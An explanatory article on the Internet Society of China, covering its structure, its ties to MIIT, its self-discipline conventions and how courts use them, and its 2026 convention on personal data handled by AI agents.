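# The Internet Society of China and Industry Self-Regulation of AI

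## What the Internet Society of China is and who directs it

The Internet Society of China (中国互联网协会, ISC) is the national association of China's internet industry. Most of its members are organisations, including telecom carriers, internet companies, equipment makers, universities and research institutes. The association writes voluntary codes of conduct, which it calls self-discipline conventions, and invites companies to sign them. The best known is a general pledge of 2002. In July 2026 it issued a convention on how AI agents (systems that can operate other software on a user's behalf) handle personal information. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms and much of the internet industry, supervises the association. The similarly named Internet Society (ISOC), an international non-profit, is unrelated.

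### Founding, members and standing work

More than 70 sponsors founded the Internet Society of China (ISC) on 25 May 2001. In a profile for the Internet Governance Forum, a UN forum on internet policy, the ISC describes them as network access carriers, internet service providers, equipment manufacturers and research institutes. The big carriers were state-owned, so the founders from industry included state companies.

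Published membership figures differ more than eightfold, mainly because they date from different years. The figure of 140, which reference works still repeat, comes from a July 2002 Associated Press report. The association's own figure is "more than 1200", and the latest year it can be tied to is 2020. The association does not seem to have published a newer count, so its present membership is uncertain. Membership is also a poor guide to the reach of the conventions, because a company can sign one without joining the association.

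The Internet Society of China (ISC) does much more than issue conventions, though it still produces new ones. DoNews' *互联网* reports that 61 organisations signed one on interoperability between platforms in October 2025. In a longer, undated profile, the ISC lists a complaints centre for spam and other unwanted messages, named 12321 and set up in 2008, and a separate centre for reports of illegal content, which had received more than 3 million reports since 2004. The association also promotes credit ratings for internet companies to help build trust online. It has co-hosted a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the international body that writes the internet's core protocols. CNIC, a computing centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reported in 2026 that the ISC had helped to launch a programme for young Chinese researchers in IETF work. The ISC has published an annual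 report on the development of the Chinese internet for 25 years and has hosted the China Internet Conference for as long. 新华网's *2026中国互联网大会在京开幕* (2026) records that the 25th conference opened in Beijing on 8 July 2026, and 王 and 张 (2026) counted more than 20 forums over its three days.

### The articles of 2001

The Internet Society of China adopted its articles of association on 22 May 2001, three days before its inauguration (Internet Society of China, 2001). The articles are the fullest public account of how the association is meant to work.

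The association's stated purposes include passing the industry's wishes and "reasonable requirements" up to government departments and publicising the state's policies and laws among its members. It is also to draw up and carry out industry rules and self-discipline agreements. The aims listed for those agreements are better service, protection of consumers and of the industry's interests, and "guaranteeing the information safety of the state". Self-regulation therefore had a state purpose as well as commercial ones from the beginning. The last task listed is to take on whatever matters its members, other organisations or the competent government departments entrust to it.

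Companies and research, educational or academic organisations connected with the internet industry may join if the authorities have approved their establishment. Individuals may join if they are Chinese citizens with some speciality and a record of contributions to the field. The standing council, a smaller committee that acts between meetings of the full council, approves each application. Members vote, pay dues, carry out the association's resolutions and complete work it assigns to them. They can leave at any time by letter, and a member that fails to pay dues for a year without good reason is treated as having left. The heaviest penalty in the articles is expulsion, which the standing council can impose and announce when a member seriously breaches them.

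An assembly of members' representatives, nominally the society's highest authority, meets every three years and elects the council. The council then elects a president (the "chair" in most English reports), several vice-presidents and a secretary-general, who runs the office full-time. They serve three-year terms, with a limit of two terms in the same post and an age limit of 70. They must also adhere to the Communist Party's political line and have "good political qualities". Elections must follow "full gestation and negotiation", a stock phrase in Chinese organisational rules. In practice, it usually means that influential people have agreed on the candidates before the vote.

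The association has more than 25 working committees, which hold their own elections. 新华网's *中国互联网协会网络文化与数字传媒工作委员会换届大会在京召开* (2026) describes one, at the committee on online culture and digital media. Representatives of 44 member organisations met on 16 June 2026, approved a report on the previous term and revised working rules, and re-elected the chair, Wu Suoning, with eleven deputies. The deputies included managers from Beijing Mobile and from a China Unicom subsidiary, a media professor and the head of a sports streaming site. Pei Wei, a deputy secretary-general of the ISC, spoke for the secretariat. She reminded the committee that the association had set it up, and asked its new leaders to keep to the "correct orientation", the usual official term for content that follows the Party's guidance.

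The society's money comes from dues, donations, interest and income from activities and services. The list of sources in its articles omits government grants, but a later article provides for audits of "state allocated funds", so the drafters evidently expected some. Staff pay and benefits follow the state's rules for public institutions. The articles give no amounts, so they do not show whether dues cover most of the costs.

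The Ministry of Information Industry, whose role later passed to MIIT, holds the powers of the supervising body:

- Amendments to the articles take effect only after the ministry has approved them and the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which registers associations, has ratified them.
- An assembly held early or late needs the ministry's review and the registrar's approval.
- So does a president, vice-president or secretary-general who is over 70 or stays beyond two terms.
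- The ministry and the registrar organise a financial audit before every change of council or of legal representative.
- Dissolution requires the ministry's approval. The ministry then directs the liquidation and, with the registrar, supervises what happens to any remaining property.

These are mostly powers to block. The articles give the ministry no say over who becomes president in an ordinary election or over the wording of a convention, apart from a general clause that places the association under the ministry's "instructions on operation".

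A later version of the articles almost certainly exists, though it is not easy to find. The association elected its sixth council in May 2026. Under the original articles, council terms last three years and can be extended by at most one year, so the first five councils' terms would have ended by 2021 at the latest. It is much more likely that the association lengthened the terms (five years each would fit exactly) than that it ignored its own rules for a long time. The details above therefore describe the association as its founders set it up, and some of them will have changed.

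### The supervising body and the other regulators

The ISC's position is normal for a Chinese association. Under what officials call dual management (双重管理), an association answers to two state organs: a registrar, which for national associations is the Ministry of Civil Affairs, and a supervising body, usually the ministry responsible for that line of business. For example, the articles of the Chinese Institute of Certified Public Accountants (中国注册会计师协会, 2018) name the Ministry of Finance as the supervising body. The institute's congress approved the articles in June 2018, but they took effect only when the Ministry of Civil Affairs ratified them in August.

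Some associations have no supervising body, either because they registered directly or because they have completed a reform known as decoupling. The notes in 北京市政府's *北京市社会团体章程示范文本*, the city's model articles, allow these associations to delete the clauses about one. But under 陕西省民政厅's *全省性行业协会商会章程示范文本*, the model for trade associations in Shaanxi province, a decoupled association lists its old supervising body as its "industry management department" and still accepts guidance and supervision from it. Both models, and an earlier national-style template, *社会团体章程示范文本* (2018), also provide for a Communist Party organisation inside the association. The ISC's 2001 articles have no such clause, which is another reason to expect that a newer version exists.

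MIIT takes an interest in the association because the ministry oversees telecom networks and the companies that run services on them, and has a mandate both to police the industry and to help it grow. USITO's *ISC Held 4th Congress and Board 1st Executive Meeting in Beijing*, a short notice, summarizes a speech to the ISC's fourth congress by MIIT's chief engineer, Zhang Feng. He set out the ministry's priorities: a national broadband network, more use of the internet in industry and farming, and firmer rules on network security and honest competition.

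The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of online content, data and generative AI services. It does much of its enforcement through campaigns. According to the ISC's 2026 report on the Chinese internet, as summarised by 王 and 张, the Qinglang ("clear and bright") campaigns removed 14.01 million items of illegal or harmful information, acted against 590,000 accounts and groups, and closed or removed more than 3,900 websites and platforms. The ISC answers to MIIT, but many of the rules that bind AI companies come from the CAC.

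The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, also appears regularly in the association's work. It has no regulatory powers of its own. Its staff draft many of the industry's codes and explain them to companies, and one of its vice-presidents spoke at the 2026 conference.

### Four chairs

Hu Qiheng, the first chair, was a computer scientist who worked on pattern recognition. She was a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences until 1996 and led the project that gave China its first full internet connection in April 1994, after helping to persuade the US National Science Foundation to allow it. She chaired the ISC from 2001 to 2013, twice the six years that the 2001 articles allow, and turned 70 in June 2004. She was still chair in about 2005, when the ISC published *Extending hope to the endless future*, an article about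 its charity work. If the ISC kept to its articles, the ministry must have approved either an exception for her or new rules.

Wu Hequan, a telecoms engineer, succeeded her in 2013. He had joined the postal and telecoms ministry's research academy in 1964 and was vice-president and chief engineer of the China Academy of Telecommunications Technology from 1997 to 2003, according to the World Economic Forum's *Wu Hequan*. He also sat on the state's advisory committee on informatisation. He no longer chairs the ISC but still appears regularly at its conference, where he gave the main lecture in 2026.

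When Shang Bing became chair, the post passed from scientists to administrators. China Vitae, a database of Chinese officials' careers, lists him as Party secretary of the carrier China Telecom from 2008 to 2011, vice-minister at MIIT from 2011 to 2015, and then chairman of China Mobile, the world's largest mobile operator by subscribers. Shine's *China's 3 telecom operators announce new chairmen* noted at the time of this last move that regulators often go on to run big state companies and that the companies swap executives. By 2020 Shang was chair of the ISC, which MIIT supervised, and 张 (2021), in *加强互联网对实体经济的支撑*, still gives him that title in July 2021.

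Yang Jie, the present chair, had earlier succeeded Shang at China Mobile. He became general manager of China Telecom in 2011, its chairman in 2016 and chairman of China Mobile in March 2019, according to Caixin's *China Mobile Names China Unicom Chief as New Chairman* (2025). He left China Mobile in October 2025, aged 63, on reaching the mandatory retirement age. In April 2026 he became secretary-general of the World Data Organization, and in May an outside director of the state satellite-internet company. The ISC also elected him chair in May, according to *独家：中国移动原董事长杨杰卸任后一直活跃在一线 这次又有新动态* (吴, 2026). He spoke as chair at the China Internet Conference in July 2026, which is sometimes given as the date of his appointment. Unlike Shang, he is not known to have held a ministry post.

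The vice-chairs have similar backgrounds. Zhao Zhiguo, a vice-chair in 2026, is a former chief engineer of MIIT. Li Zhengmao, who has also been a vice-chair, was general manager of China Telecom and, before that, a deputy general manager at both of the other big carriers, according to Informa Tech's *Dr 李 正茂董事会主席 在 全球云网宽带产业协会演讲者*.

### Non-governmental or quasi-governmental?

The Internet Society of China (ISC) calls itself a "non-profit, non-governmental organization" in its profile for the Internet Governance Forum. Its exhibitor entry in *Converging Digital Intelligence for an Accessible Future*, on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, lists it under "Civil Society" and describes it as a body that the industry formed voluntarily. However, Rebecca MacKinnon, who studies internet freedom, called the ISC "quasi-governmental" in her 2012 book *Consent of the Networked*.

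Some facts support the association's account of itself. It is a separate legal person, companies join and leave by choice, and their representatives elect the council. Dues provide at least part of its funding. Its articles give it no power to fine a company or withdraw a licence, and a company that ignores it breaks no law by doing so.

Other facts support MacKinnon's term. The ministry approved the association's creation and must approve any change to its articles. The association's leaders must follow the Party's line, its staff are paid on the public-sector model, and one of its basic tasks is to publicise state policy. A former vice-minister has chaired it, and a former MIIT chief engineer is now a vice-chair.

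The association is legally non-governmental, but "quasi-governmental" better reflects the ministry's power to block its actions. It is harder to say how far the ministry also tells the association what to do, because veto powers and career histories are only indirect evidence of that. A former vice-minister can convey the ministry's wishes to the companies, but he is also well placed to convey the companies' complaints to his old colleagues, and the articles ask the association to do both.

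The China Federation of Internet Societies, a separate body that organised its own convention on AI agents in November 2026, has closer ties to the state than the ISC. None of the ISC's four chairs was a serving ministry official while in the post, and Yang had left China Mobile seven months before his election. The federation's chair, Niu Yibing, is also a serving deputy director of the CAC, according to 第一财经's *第六届中国新电商大会在吉林省吉林市举行* (2026).

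## How a self-discipline convention is made and enforced

The general pledge of 2002 (中国互联网行业自律公约) is the clearest example of how the ISC's conventions work. Signatories promise to obey the law, keep harmful material off their services, compete fairly and protect users' data. If a company breaks these promises, the association can only criticise it or remove it from the pledge. Later conventions on online copyright (2005) and search engines (2012) let anyone complain, and the search engine convention also provides for public censure and referral to regulators. Since 2022, a rule of the Supreme People's Court has expressly allowed judges to consult such conventions in unfair competition cases.

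The two English translations of the pledge differ in article 9. CECC's *Public Pledge of Self-Regulation and Professional Ethics for China's Internet Industry* (2002), a copy kept by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, has an extra item about removing unlawful material. DigiChina's *China Internet Sector Self-Discipline Convention* (2002), from a translation project at Stanford, leaves out the item on links. Both include the Chinese original, so readers can resolve such differences by checking it.

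### Who signs and what they promise

Any participant in China's internet industry that accepts the pledge's rules can apply to join (article 28). The industry includes research and teaching as well as network operation, online services and product development (article 2). The pledge took effect once the legal representatives of its sponsors, or their delegates, had signed it, and the ISC then had 30 days to publish it (article 26). Companies that joined later accepted the existing text, which can be changed only if the ISC or a tenth of the signatories propose an amendment and two-thirds of the signatories agree (article 27). Only the ISC can interpret the pledge (article 30).

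The main promises are these:

- **Competition (article 7).** Signatories support lawful, fair and orderly competition and oppose improper methods.
- **User data (article 8).** They keep users' information confidential and do not use it for anything unrelated to what they have promised those users.
- **Content (article 9).** Companies that provide information services do not produce or spread material that endangers state security or social stability, breaks the law, or is superstitious or obscene. They supervise what users post, remove harmful material promptly and do not link to sites that contain it.
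- **Access (article 10).** Companies that connect websites to the internet check those sites, both Chinese and foreign, and refuse to connect any that publish harmful information.
- **Security (article 13).** Signatories work together against malicious code and oppose hacking.

Much of this repeats the law. Article 6 is a promise to follow state internet rules, and China had already outlawed hacking and copyright infringement. The State Council's Measures on Internet Information Services, in force since September 2000, barred websites from spreading obscenity, superstition and material that threatened state security or social stability. A site that discovered such material had to stop transmitting it, keep a record and report it to the authorities.

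The pledge went further than those measures, which dealt with what a company carried on its own site. Articles 9 and 10 also cover material a company links to and other people's websites that it provides access to. Article 9 also asks companies to supervise users' posts, rather than only act on what they happen to find. The pledge defines "harmful information" only through the examples in article 9, so a cautious company might remove more than the law required.

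Article 8 also added to existing legal protections in 2002, because China then had no general law on personal data. Its weakness is that each company chooses what to promise its users. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires companies to have a clear and reasonable purpose for handling personal data, so a company that agrees to Article 8 today is mostly agreeing to obey the law.

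### The charge of censorship

Critics outside China objected mainly to the rules on content. Yahoo, the American web portal, signed the pledge in 2002. That summer, Human Rights Watch urged it to withdraw, arguing that the company would become a censor for the Chinese state. Yahoo replied that the pledge's content restrictions were no more demanding than existing Chinese law.

Yahoo was largely right about material on its own pages. Its reply was weaker on links, which mattered a lot to a company known for its web directory and search. Article 10, the broadest of the content rules, applies to companies that provide internet access, which is a different business from running a portal.

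The pledge itself probably didn't force anyone to censor. The association's penalties were slight, while the authorities could suspend a commercial website or revoke its licence under the 2000 measures. Foreign companies that signed can more fairly be criticised for volunteering to do work that they could otherwise have described as a legal obligation. Refusing may have been risky, since the ministry that supervised the association also regulated the companies, but it is unclear how much pressure they felt.

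### Complaints, penalties and exit

Under article 22, any signatory can report another for breaking the pledge and ask the ISC to investigate. The ISC can also investigate on its own initiative, and it reports the findings to all signatories. Users have no right to complain, even though article 8 exists for their benefit. A user whose data a company has misused would have to persuade a rival company or the ISC to take up the matter.

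Article 23 allows a penalty only if the ISC has verified the breach and the breach has had a harmful effect. The ISC can then circulate a notice of criticism among the signatories or cancel the company's participation in the pledge. CECC's English translation refers to revoking "membership", which could suggest expulsion from the ISC, but the Chinese refers only to membership of the pledge. There is no provision for fines, compensation or a public announcement.

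The pledge also sets no deadlines for the procedure and gives the accused no right to a hearing or an appeal. A signatory that thinks the ISC has acted unlawfully or unfairly can report it to the ISC's supervising department (article 24). For disputes between signatories, article 21 recommends talks and allows any of them to ask the ISC to mediate.

A signatory can leave by telling the ISC (article 28), with no reason or notice period required. The heaviest penalty therefore puts a company outside the convention, which it could have left at any time, even during an investigation. The ISC is supposed to publish the names of companies that join and leave, so leaving could still damage a company's reputation.

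It is unclear how often the ISC has punished signatories. A notice that circulates only among signatories may leave no public trace, so a lack of publicity would be weak evidence that the ISC never issues such notices. Removals should be easier to detect from the published lists, although the pledge does not require the ISC to say whether it removed a company or the company left.

### What changed in 2005 and 2012

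The two later conventions are also voluntary, but their enforcement clauses differ from those of the 2002 pledge in several ways.

| | General pledge (2002) | Online copyright (2005) | Search engines (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | The ISC | The ISC's copyright alliance | The ISC's self-discipline committee |
| Who can report a breach | Other signatories | Any organisation or individual | Any organisation or individual |
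| Penalties | Notice among signatories, or removal | Notice among signatories, or removal | Internal warning, public censure in national media, or other measures |
| Disputes between signatories | Talks or ISC mediation | A dedicated mediation centre | Talks, mediation if both sides agree, then proposals to regulators |
| Complaints about the administrator | To its supervising department | To its supervising department | No provision |
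| Leaving | Notice to the administrator | Notice to the administrator | Written notice to the administrator |

Under the text in DigiChina's *China Internet Network Copyright Self-Discipline Convention* (2005), the convention was to take effect once 20 members had signed. Anyone could complain, which made sense for copyright because the people with most reason to complain are often writers, musicians and film companies from outside the internet industry. The alliance's secretariat was to receive notifications and counter-notifications. In such systems, a rights holder normally sends a notice that material infringes copyright, and whoever posted it can answer with a counter-notice. The convention left the details of this procedure, and of the mediation centre, to separate rules. The Internet Society of China records an agreement with the Supreme Court to cooperate on mediating copyright disputes.

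The search engine convention came out of a commercial dispute between Baidu and Qihoo 360, a security software company. Qihoo launched a search engine in August 2012 to compete with Baidu, which had more than 70% of the market. The two were soon blocking each other's services. They also disagreed about robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated programs called crawlers which pages they may read. The file cannot stop a crawler, so it works only if search companies choose to respect it. Rumours spread that Qihoo's crawler was ignoring Baidu's instructions.

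According to a news report reposted in infoz2u's *China's Baidu and Qihoo 360 sign pact meant to resolve dispute* (2012), Baidu, Qihoo and ten other search providers signed the convention on 1 November 2012, and government regulators supported the ISC in drafting it. The Next Web's *Chinese government calls "self-discipline convention" to resolve search feud* (2012) relays a Chinese newspaper's account that MIIT called the meeting so that executives would sign. If these reports are right, the ministry was directly involved in bringing this convention about.

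The text in DigiChina's *Self-Discipline Convention for Internet Search Engine Services* (2012) shows that the rules placed duties on both search engines and website owners. Search engines had to respect robots.txt (article 7). Website owners could restrict a search engine only for a reason that the industry generally accepted as reasonable, and they could not use the file to compete unfairly (article 8). Baidu could therefore object to Qihoo ignoring its instructions, and Qihoo could object to being shut out. If a search engine had already copied content in breach of robots.txt, it had to delete that content after a valid notice from the rights holder (article 9).

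Public censure is a stronger penalty than a notice circulated among competitors, because customers and investors may see it. Referral to regulators probably matters more. If mediation fails, the ISC's committee can propose a solution to the relevant government departments (article 16). When companies cannot agree on a question, the committee can hold a vote among search companies and use the result as an important basis for its proposals (article 20). The vote does not bind the regulators, but it gives the industry a way to influence them.

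Scholars disagree about how much industry bodies should do on their own. Zhang (2018), in *Dilemma and Method on the Self-regulation of Personal Data Protection*, found that self-regulation of personal data generally has low participation and poor enforcement, and lacks effective supervision and penalties. She considers it necessary but insufficient, and wants moderate government involvement. Li Honglei, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *论互联网的规制体制* that the state should give industry groups more of the work and a part in regulatory decisions. He still wants the government to supervise these groups, so he and Zhang differ more in emphasis than in principle.

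### How a voluntary code can gain legal force

A voluntary promise becomes binding if lawmakers later require the same thing, as with the limits on using personal data. Even before then, courts can consider it under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, because Article 2 requires businesses to act in good faith and observe "business ethics" (商业道德). *Anti–Unfair Competition Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2025) compares the old and new texts and shows that this duty survived the revision that took effect on 15 October 2025. Judges use the article for conduct that the law does not specifically describe, and a convention can then serve as evidence of what an industry considers ethical.

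The leading internet case under this article is Qihoo 360 v. Tencent. Qihoo had released KouKou Bodyguard, a program aimed at Tencent's messaging software QQ. It displayed warnings that QQ had serious health problems, pressed users to install Qihoo's own security product and replaced parts of the QQ interface with Qihoo's. In 2010, according to The Next Web, MIIT ordered the two companies to make peace and publish apologies. Tencent still sued in June 2011. The Guangdong high court found unfair competition and commercial disparagement, and ordered Qihoo and an affiliate to apologise publicly and pay 5 million yuan.

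The Supreme People's Court upheld that decision on 18 February 2014. According to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the judges considered Tencent's business model legitimate. Tencent gave away a messaging service and earned money from advertising and paid extras, as many internet companies did, including Qihoo. Qihoo had used Tencent's huge user base to promote its own product, and had disparaged QQ to do so. Qihoo argued that it was innovating in the free spirit of the internet. The court answered that if technical progress alone excused interference with other companies' products, the result would be a "law of the jungle".

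The Supreme People's Court's digest, *最高人民法院知识产权案件年度报告（2014 年）摘要*, gives the test as whether the conduct violated good faith and the business ethics recognised in the internet industry, and harmed someone's lawful interests. Courts can therefore draw on a convention, since a text that the main companies have signed is good evidence of the ethics they recognise. Judges can also develop standards themselves. In another case that year, between Qihoo and Baidu, the court held that security software should interfere with other services only as far as its function requires.

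The dispute over robots.txt also went to court. On 7 August 2014, the Beijing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court ordered Qihoo to pay Baidu 700,000 yuan, including 500,000 for economic losses, China Daily (2014) reported. Baidu had asked for 100 million. SHINE's *Court backs Baidu against Qihoo* reports that the court found Qihoo had taken Baidu's content without consent in August 2012 and had ignored robots.txt, a widely accepted industry rule.

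Qihoo did this more than two months before it signed the search engine convention, so it had not yet made the promise in article 7. The industry's existing practice was enough for the court to find against Qihoo. The hearing took place in October 2013, almost a year after both companies had signed, so the ISC's mediation either never happened or failed to end the dispute.

The Supreme People's Court made the role of conventions explicit in an interpretation that took effect on 20 March 2022. According to the translation in Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues Judicial Interpretation of Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2022), courts can treat a code of conduct as business ethics if companies in a specific field generally follow and recognise it. When deciding whether a company has violated business ethics, courts "may refer to" the self-discipline conventions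 of industry associations, among other documents.

This wording gives judges a choice. They must also consider the company's state of mind, the choices of its trading partners, and the effects on consumers, competition and the public interest. A convention that few companies have signed, or that most signatories ignore, would be poor evidence of a generally accepted rule. It is less clear how much weight courts give to the ISC's conventions.

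A convention could apply more widely in court than under its own terms. The test is what the industry recognises, so a judge could use a widely accepted convention against a company that never signed it or has since left. The claimant would usually be a competitor, however, and would have to show harm to its own interests. An ordinary user whose data a company had misused would have to sue under a different law.

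Some legal scholars doubt that industry agreement should count for so much. Fan (2015), in *Trade Practice and Unfair Competition*, accepts that robots.txt was a recognised practice but not that it was a good one, because it could not reconcile the conflicting interests in search. He argues that publishers should not be able to use the file to keep search engines out, although searching should have limits. He also concludes that both Baidu and Qihoo had competed unfairly. Kong (2025), in *The Evolution and Reconstruction of Business Ethics Standards in Anti-Unfair Competition Law*, describes a wider shift in Chinese law, from judging conduct by what an industry accepts to judging it by whether it distorts competition. He would normally give priority to the second test. Under that approach, the signatures of a dozen search companies would help to show what the industry accepts, but a court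 would still have to consider whether their rule protected competition or only the companies that wrote it.

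## What the association has done on AI

The Internet Society of China's main work on AI is the Self-Discipline Convention on Personal Information Protection for AI Agents (《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》) of July 2026. In it, 31 companies promised to protect the personal information that their AI agents handle. The association also has a convention on mini-programs and a working group on agents, and it has published guides, standards, an annual report that covers AI and a warning about AI fraud. None of this work is legally binding in itself, and very little of it concerns severe risks from advanced models.

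### The release of the agent convention

The association almost certainly released the convention on 9 July. 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026) puts the release on 13 July, at a forum of the China Internet Conference, but the conference had ended on 10 July, according to People's Daily Online's *25th China Internet Conference kicks off in Beijing* (2026). The agenda in ITBear's *2026中国互联网大会7月8日启幕，多板块论坛共探互联网创新发展新路径* (2026) lists the forum for 9 July. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest of industry news, also dates the forum to 9 July, although it files the item under 13 July. The later date is probably when the news reached the press.

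Two of the association's working committees issued the convention jointly: one for the mobile internet, and one for users' rights and personal information, which hosted the forum. The digest lists Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcengine (the cloud business of TikTok's owner, ByteDance) among the signatories. 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026) adds Meituan, a delivery company, and Lianshang, which is best known for a Wi-Fi sharing app.

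These reports name only six of the 31 signatories, so the convention's reach is hard to judge. Volcengine mainly sells services to businesses, and its signature may not cover Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot for consumers. Phone makers matter because an agent built into a phone's operating system can see more than one confined to a single app, but none of the six is a big phone maker. Huawei, Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi helped draft the separate convention of November 2026, according to 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026), but it is unclear whether they signed this one.

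Wei Ran, the chief engineer of CAICT, explained the convention at the forum. Officials from MIIT and from the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces competition and consumer law, attended. Their presence suggests that both regulators were comfortable with the text, but it does not make the promises legally binding.

### Why agents strain ordinary consent rules

China's Personal Information Protection Law generally requires a company to get a person's consent before it handles their data, with exceptions such as when the company needs the data to carry out a contract with that person. Consent has to be informed, voluntary and explicit, and the company must ask again if the purpose, the method or the kind of data changes. To pass the data to another company, it generally needs separate consent, and it must say who will receive the data and what they will do with it.

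These rules suit an app that collects known data for a known purpose, but agents are less predictable. The government's May 2026 policy document on agents defines them, in the translation published by Sinocism, as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. Zhu Dianjun, a vice-president of Tencent, told 科技日报 in *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) that data no longer stays inside one application but moves between models, tools, systems and users. Wu Hequan, the association's former chair, added that an agent may repeatedly call on tools, other models and other agents during a single task.

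A family trip can serve as an illustration. 王 and 张 describe a user who asks for a weekend away with a child on a budget of 5,000 yuan, and who gets back a plan covering transport, a hotel and tickets. Suppose that the agent then makes the bookings:

1. It reads the user's calendar and messages to find a free weekend.
2. It gives a rail app the names and identity numbers of both parents and the child.
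3. It compares hotels in two more apps and sends the family's details to the one it chooses.
4. It buys museum tickets in a fourth app and pays for everything from the user's account.
5. It remembers the identity numbers, the budget and the child's age for next time.

The user agreed to a trip, but it is much less clear what else they agreed to. When they gave the instruction, nobody knew which hotel would receive the data, so the agent's provider could not have named it. The other parent may not know the agent exists. Chinese law treats all personal data about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a parent or guardian to consent to its use. The exception for contracts may cover the bookings, since a hotel needs to know who is coming, but it fits the calendar, the messages and the agent's memory much less well.

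An agent could ask for permission at every step, but then the user would do nearly as much work as before, and many people would soon approve requests without reading them. A single broad permission at the start is more convenient but is hardly informed consent. A compromise is to ask only before the most important steps, such as a payment or the transfer of an identity number. Siemens's vice-president for cybersecurity similarly suggested to 科技日报 that the amount of human supervision and authorisation should depend on the task's risk.

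Better notices would help a little. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, 私隱專員公署 (2026), advises organisations to define why an agent will collect and process personal data and to explain its use clearly in their privacy statements. However, a notice written in advance can often describe only the types of recipient, because the agent chooses the specific recipients later.

### What the signatories promised

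The full text of the convention is not easy to find, so most of what is publicly known about its duties comes from Wei Ran's explanation and short press reports. TechNode says the convention aims to standardise how agents collect, process and use personal data. According to 凤凰网科技, Wei said companies must set up risk controls at every stage, including data collection, storage and processing.

These headings are broad. For an agent, control over collection might mean reading one relevant message instead of a whole inbox. Control over storage might mean a time limit on what the agent remembers, or a way for the user to delete it. It is unclear whether the convention is this detailed. The press reports do not mention consent, breach reporting, penalties or how a company can leave. The association's older conventions had clauses on penalties and exit, so this one may well have them too, but the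 older clauses varied too much to predict its terms.

The missing detail matters because the law already requires companies to keep personal data secure and to collect no more than they need. The convention adds little if it only repeats these requirements. It would add more if it settled questions specific to agents, such as how long an agent can keep its memory, or which company is responsible when one company's agent leaks data from another company's app.

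雷峰网 and 凤凰网科技 both credit the convention with filling a gap in the rules for agents, a claim that is hard to assess without the convention's text. Their reports also read like publicity for Lianshang. Both repeat a promise by its chief executive, Xu Peng, to build a system that protects personal information throughout an agent's life cycle, but neither says when the system will be ready or how to tell whether it works.

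Tencent has been more specific about its own practice. Zhu told 科技日报 that the company defines each agent's identity and permissions, automatically blocks high-risk operations, and records the data an agent accesses, the tools it calls and the tasks it carries out. Such records could help establish what an agent did with someone's data. But Zhu was describing Tencent's systems in November, and the July convention may not require any of this. Records that only Tencent can read would also be of limited use to outsiders checking whether the company had kept its promise.

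### The convention on mini-programs

TechNode reports that the association also released a convention on mini-programs, which Tencent, Ant Group, Baidu and other platform operators signed. A mini-program is a small application that runs inside a larger one, such as Tencent's WeChat or Ant's Alipay, so people can order food or buy a ticket without installing another app. The platform typically provides the login and payment systems, while an outside developer runs the service, so users may not know which of the two holds their data.

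TechNode does not describe the signatories' duties. The two conventions probably overlap, because an agent inside WeChat or Alipay would often use mini-programs to finish a task. If the agent in the illustration bought the museum tickets this way, the family's data could pass through the agent's provider, the platform and the developer of the museum's mini-program. Tencent and Baidu signed both conventions and may have more than one of these roles.

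### The working group on agents

In May 2026 the association set up a working group on the development and governance of the "agent internet", a term for networks in which agents find and deal with one another. Deputy secretary-general Pei Wei described it at the conference on 8 July, in a speech reported by 环球网's *2026中国互联网大会｜裴玮：智能体正成为AI产业化落地的关键载体* (2026). The first 35 members include AI model developers, telecom carriers, device makers, internet companies and research institutes. They work in four subgroups:

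- **Industry exchange** brings companies together and helps them find partners.
- **Trust assessment** works on standard ways to judge whether an agent is trustworthy.
- **Coordination** handles self-regulation and cooperation between different fields.
- **Rights protection** looks after users' interests.

Pei acknowledged barriers between platforms, immature systems for identity and trust, too little transparency about what agents do while they run, and incomplete protection for users. Removing the barriers makes agents more useful but can make users harder to protect, because each new connection between platforms is another route by which personal data can leave an app. The association has given one group the job of both promoting the industry and protecting its users. This is consistent with the association's articles, but it could make the group slow to recommend anything that restricts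 agents.

Identity is the most technical of these problems. An app that receives a request from an agent has to verify whose agent it is and what the user has allowed it to do. In his conference lecture, which 王 and 张 summarise, Wu Hequan described two approaches. Agents can register their identities and abilities in a central database, or each agent can hold a unique cryptographic key and present a credential that others can verify. He expects the industry to combine the two. Both approaches would make it easier to trace a misuse of data to a particular agent, but they would not show that the user had understood what they were agreeing to.

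Pei's speech did not mention any finished standard or assessment from the group, which was then about two months old.

### Reports, guides and warnings

The association's *China Internet Development Report 2026*, released at the July conference, covers AI mainly as an industry. As 王 and 张 summarise, China had more than 13.73 million standard racks of computing equipment in use in 2025, 56% more than a year earlier. Computing capacity for AI exceeded 1,590 EFLOPS, where one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. The report forecasts a shift in emphasis from building more capacity to scheduling it better, using greener energy and giving more people access.

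According to the report, the authorities publicly named more than 1,100 apps and software development kits (ready-made components that developers build into their apps) for breaking the rules on personal information in a 2025 campaign. They also checked more than 2,000 face-recognition systems and mini-programs. There are no comparable enforcement figures for the association's own conventions.

In its own annual report, the committee on online culture and digital media lists the ethical risks of AI among the industry's difficulties, along with repetitive content and barriers to selling Chinese culture abroad. At the conference, the committee and 40 companies launched an initiative on online culture, which includes the principle that technology should be used for good. Chen Jiachun, a vice-chair of the association, said it would hold discussions on copyright and on legal compliance for AI-generated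 content, so more specific work may follow.

Some of the association's other documents affect AI services without being mainly about AI. Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2025), a list of new rules, includes a guide to protecting mobile app users that the association and CAICT issued on 3 July 2025. In April 2026 the association published an initiative on platform pricing. According to GMT8 Press' *The China Internet Association has issued the "Internet Platform Price Behavior Self-discipline* (2026), one of its seven requirements concerns the use of algorithms, and platforms are not to force merchants to turn on automatic price matching.

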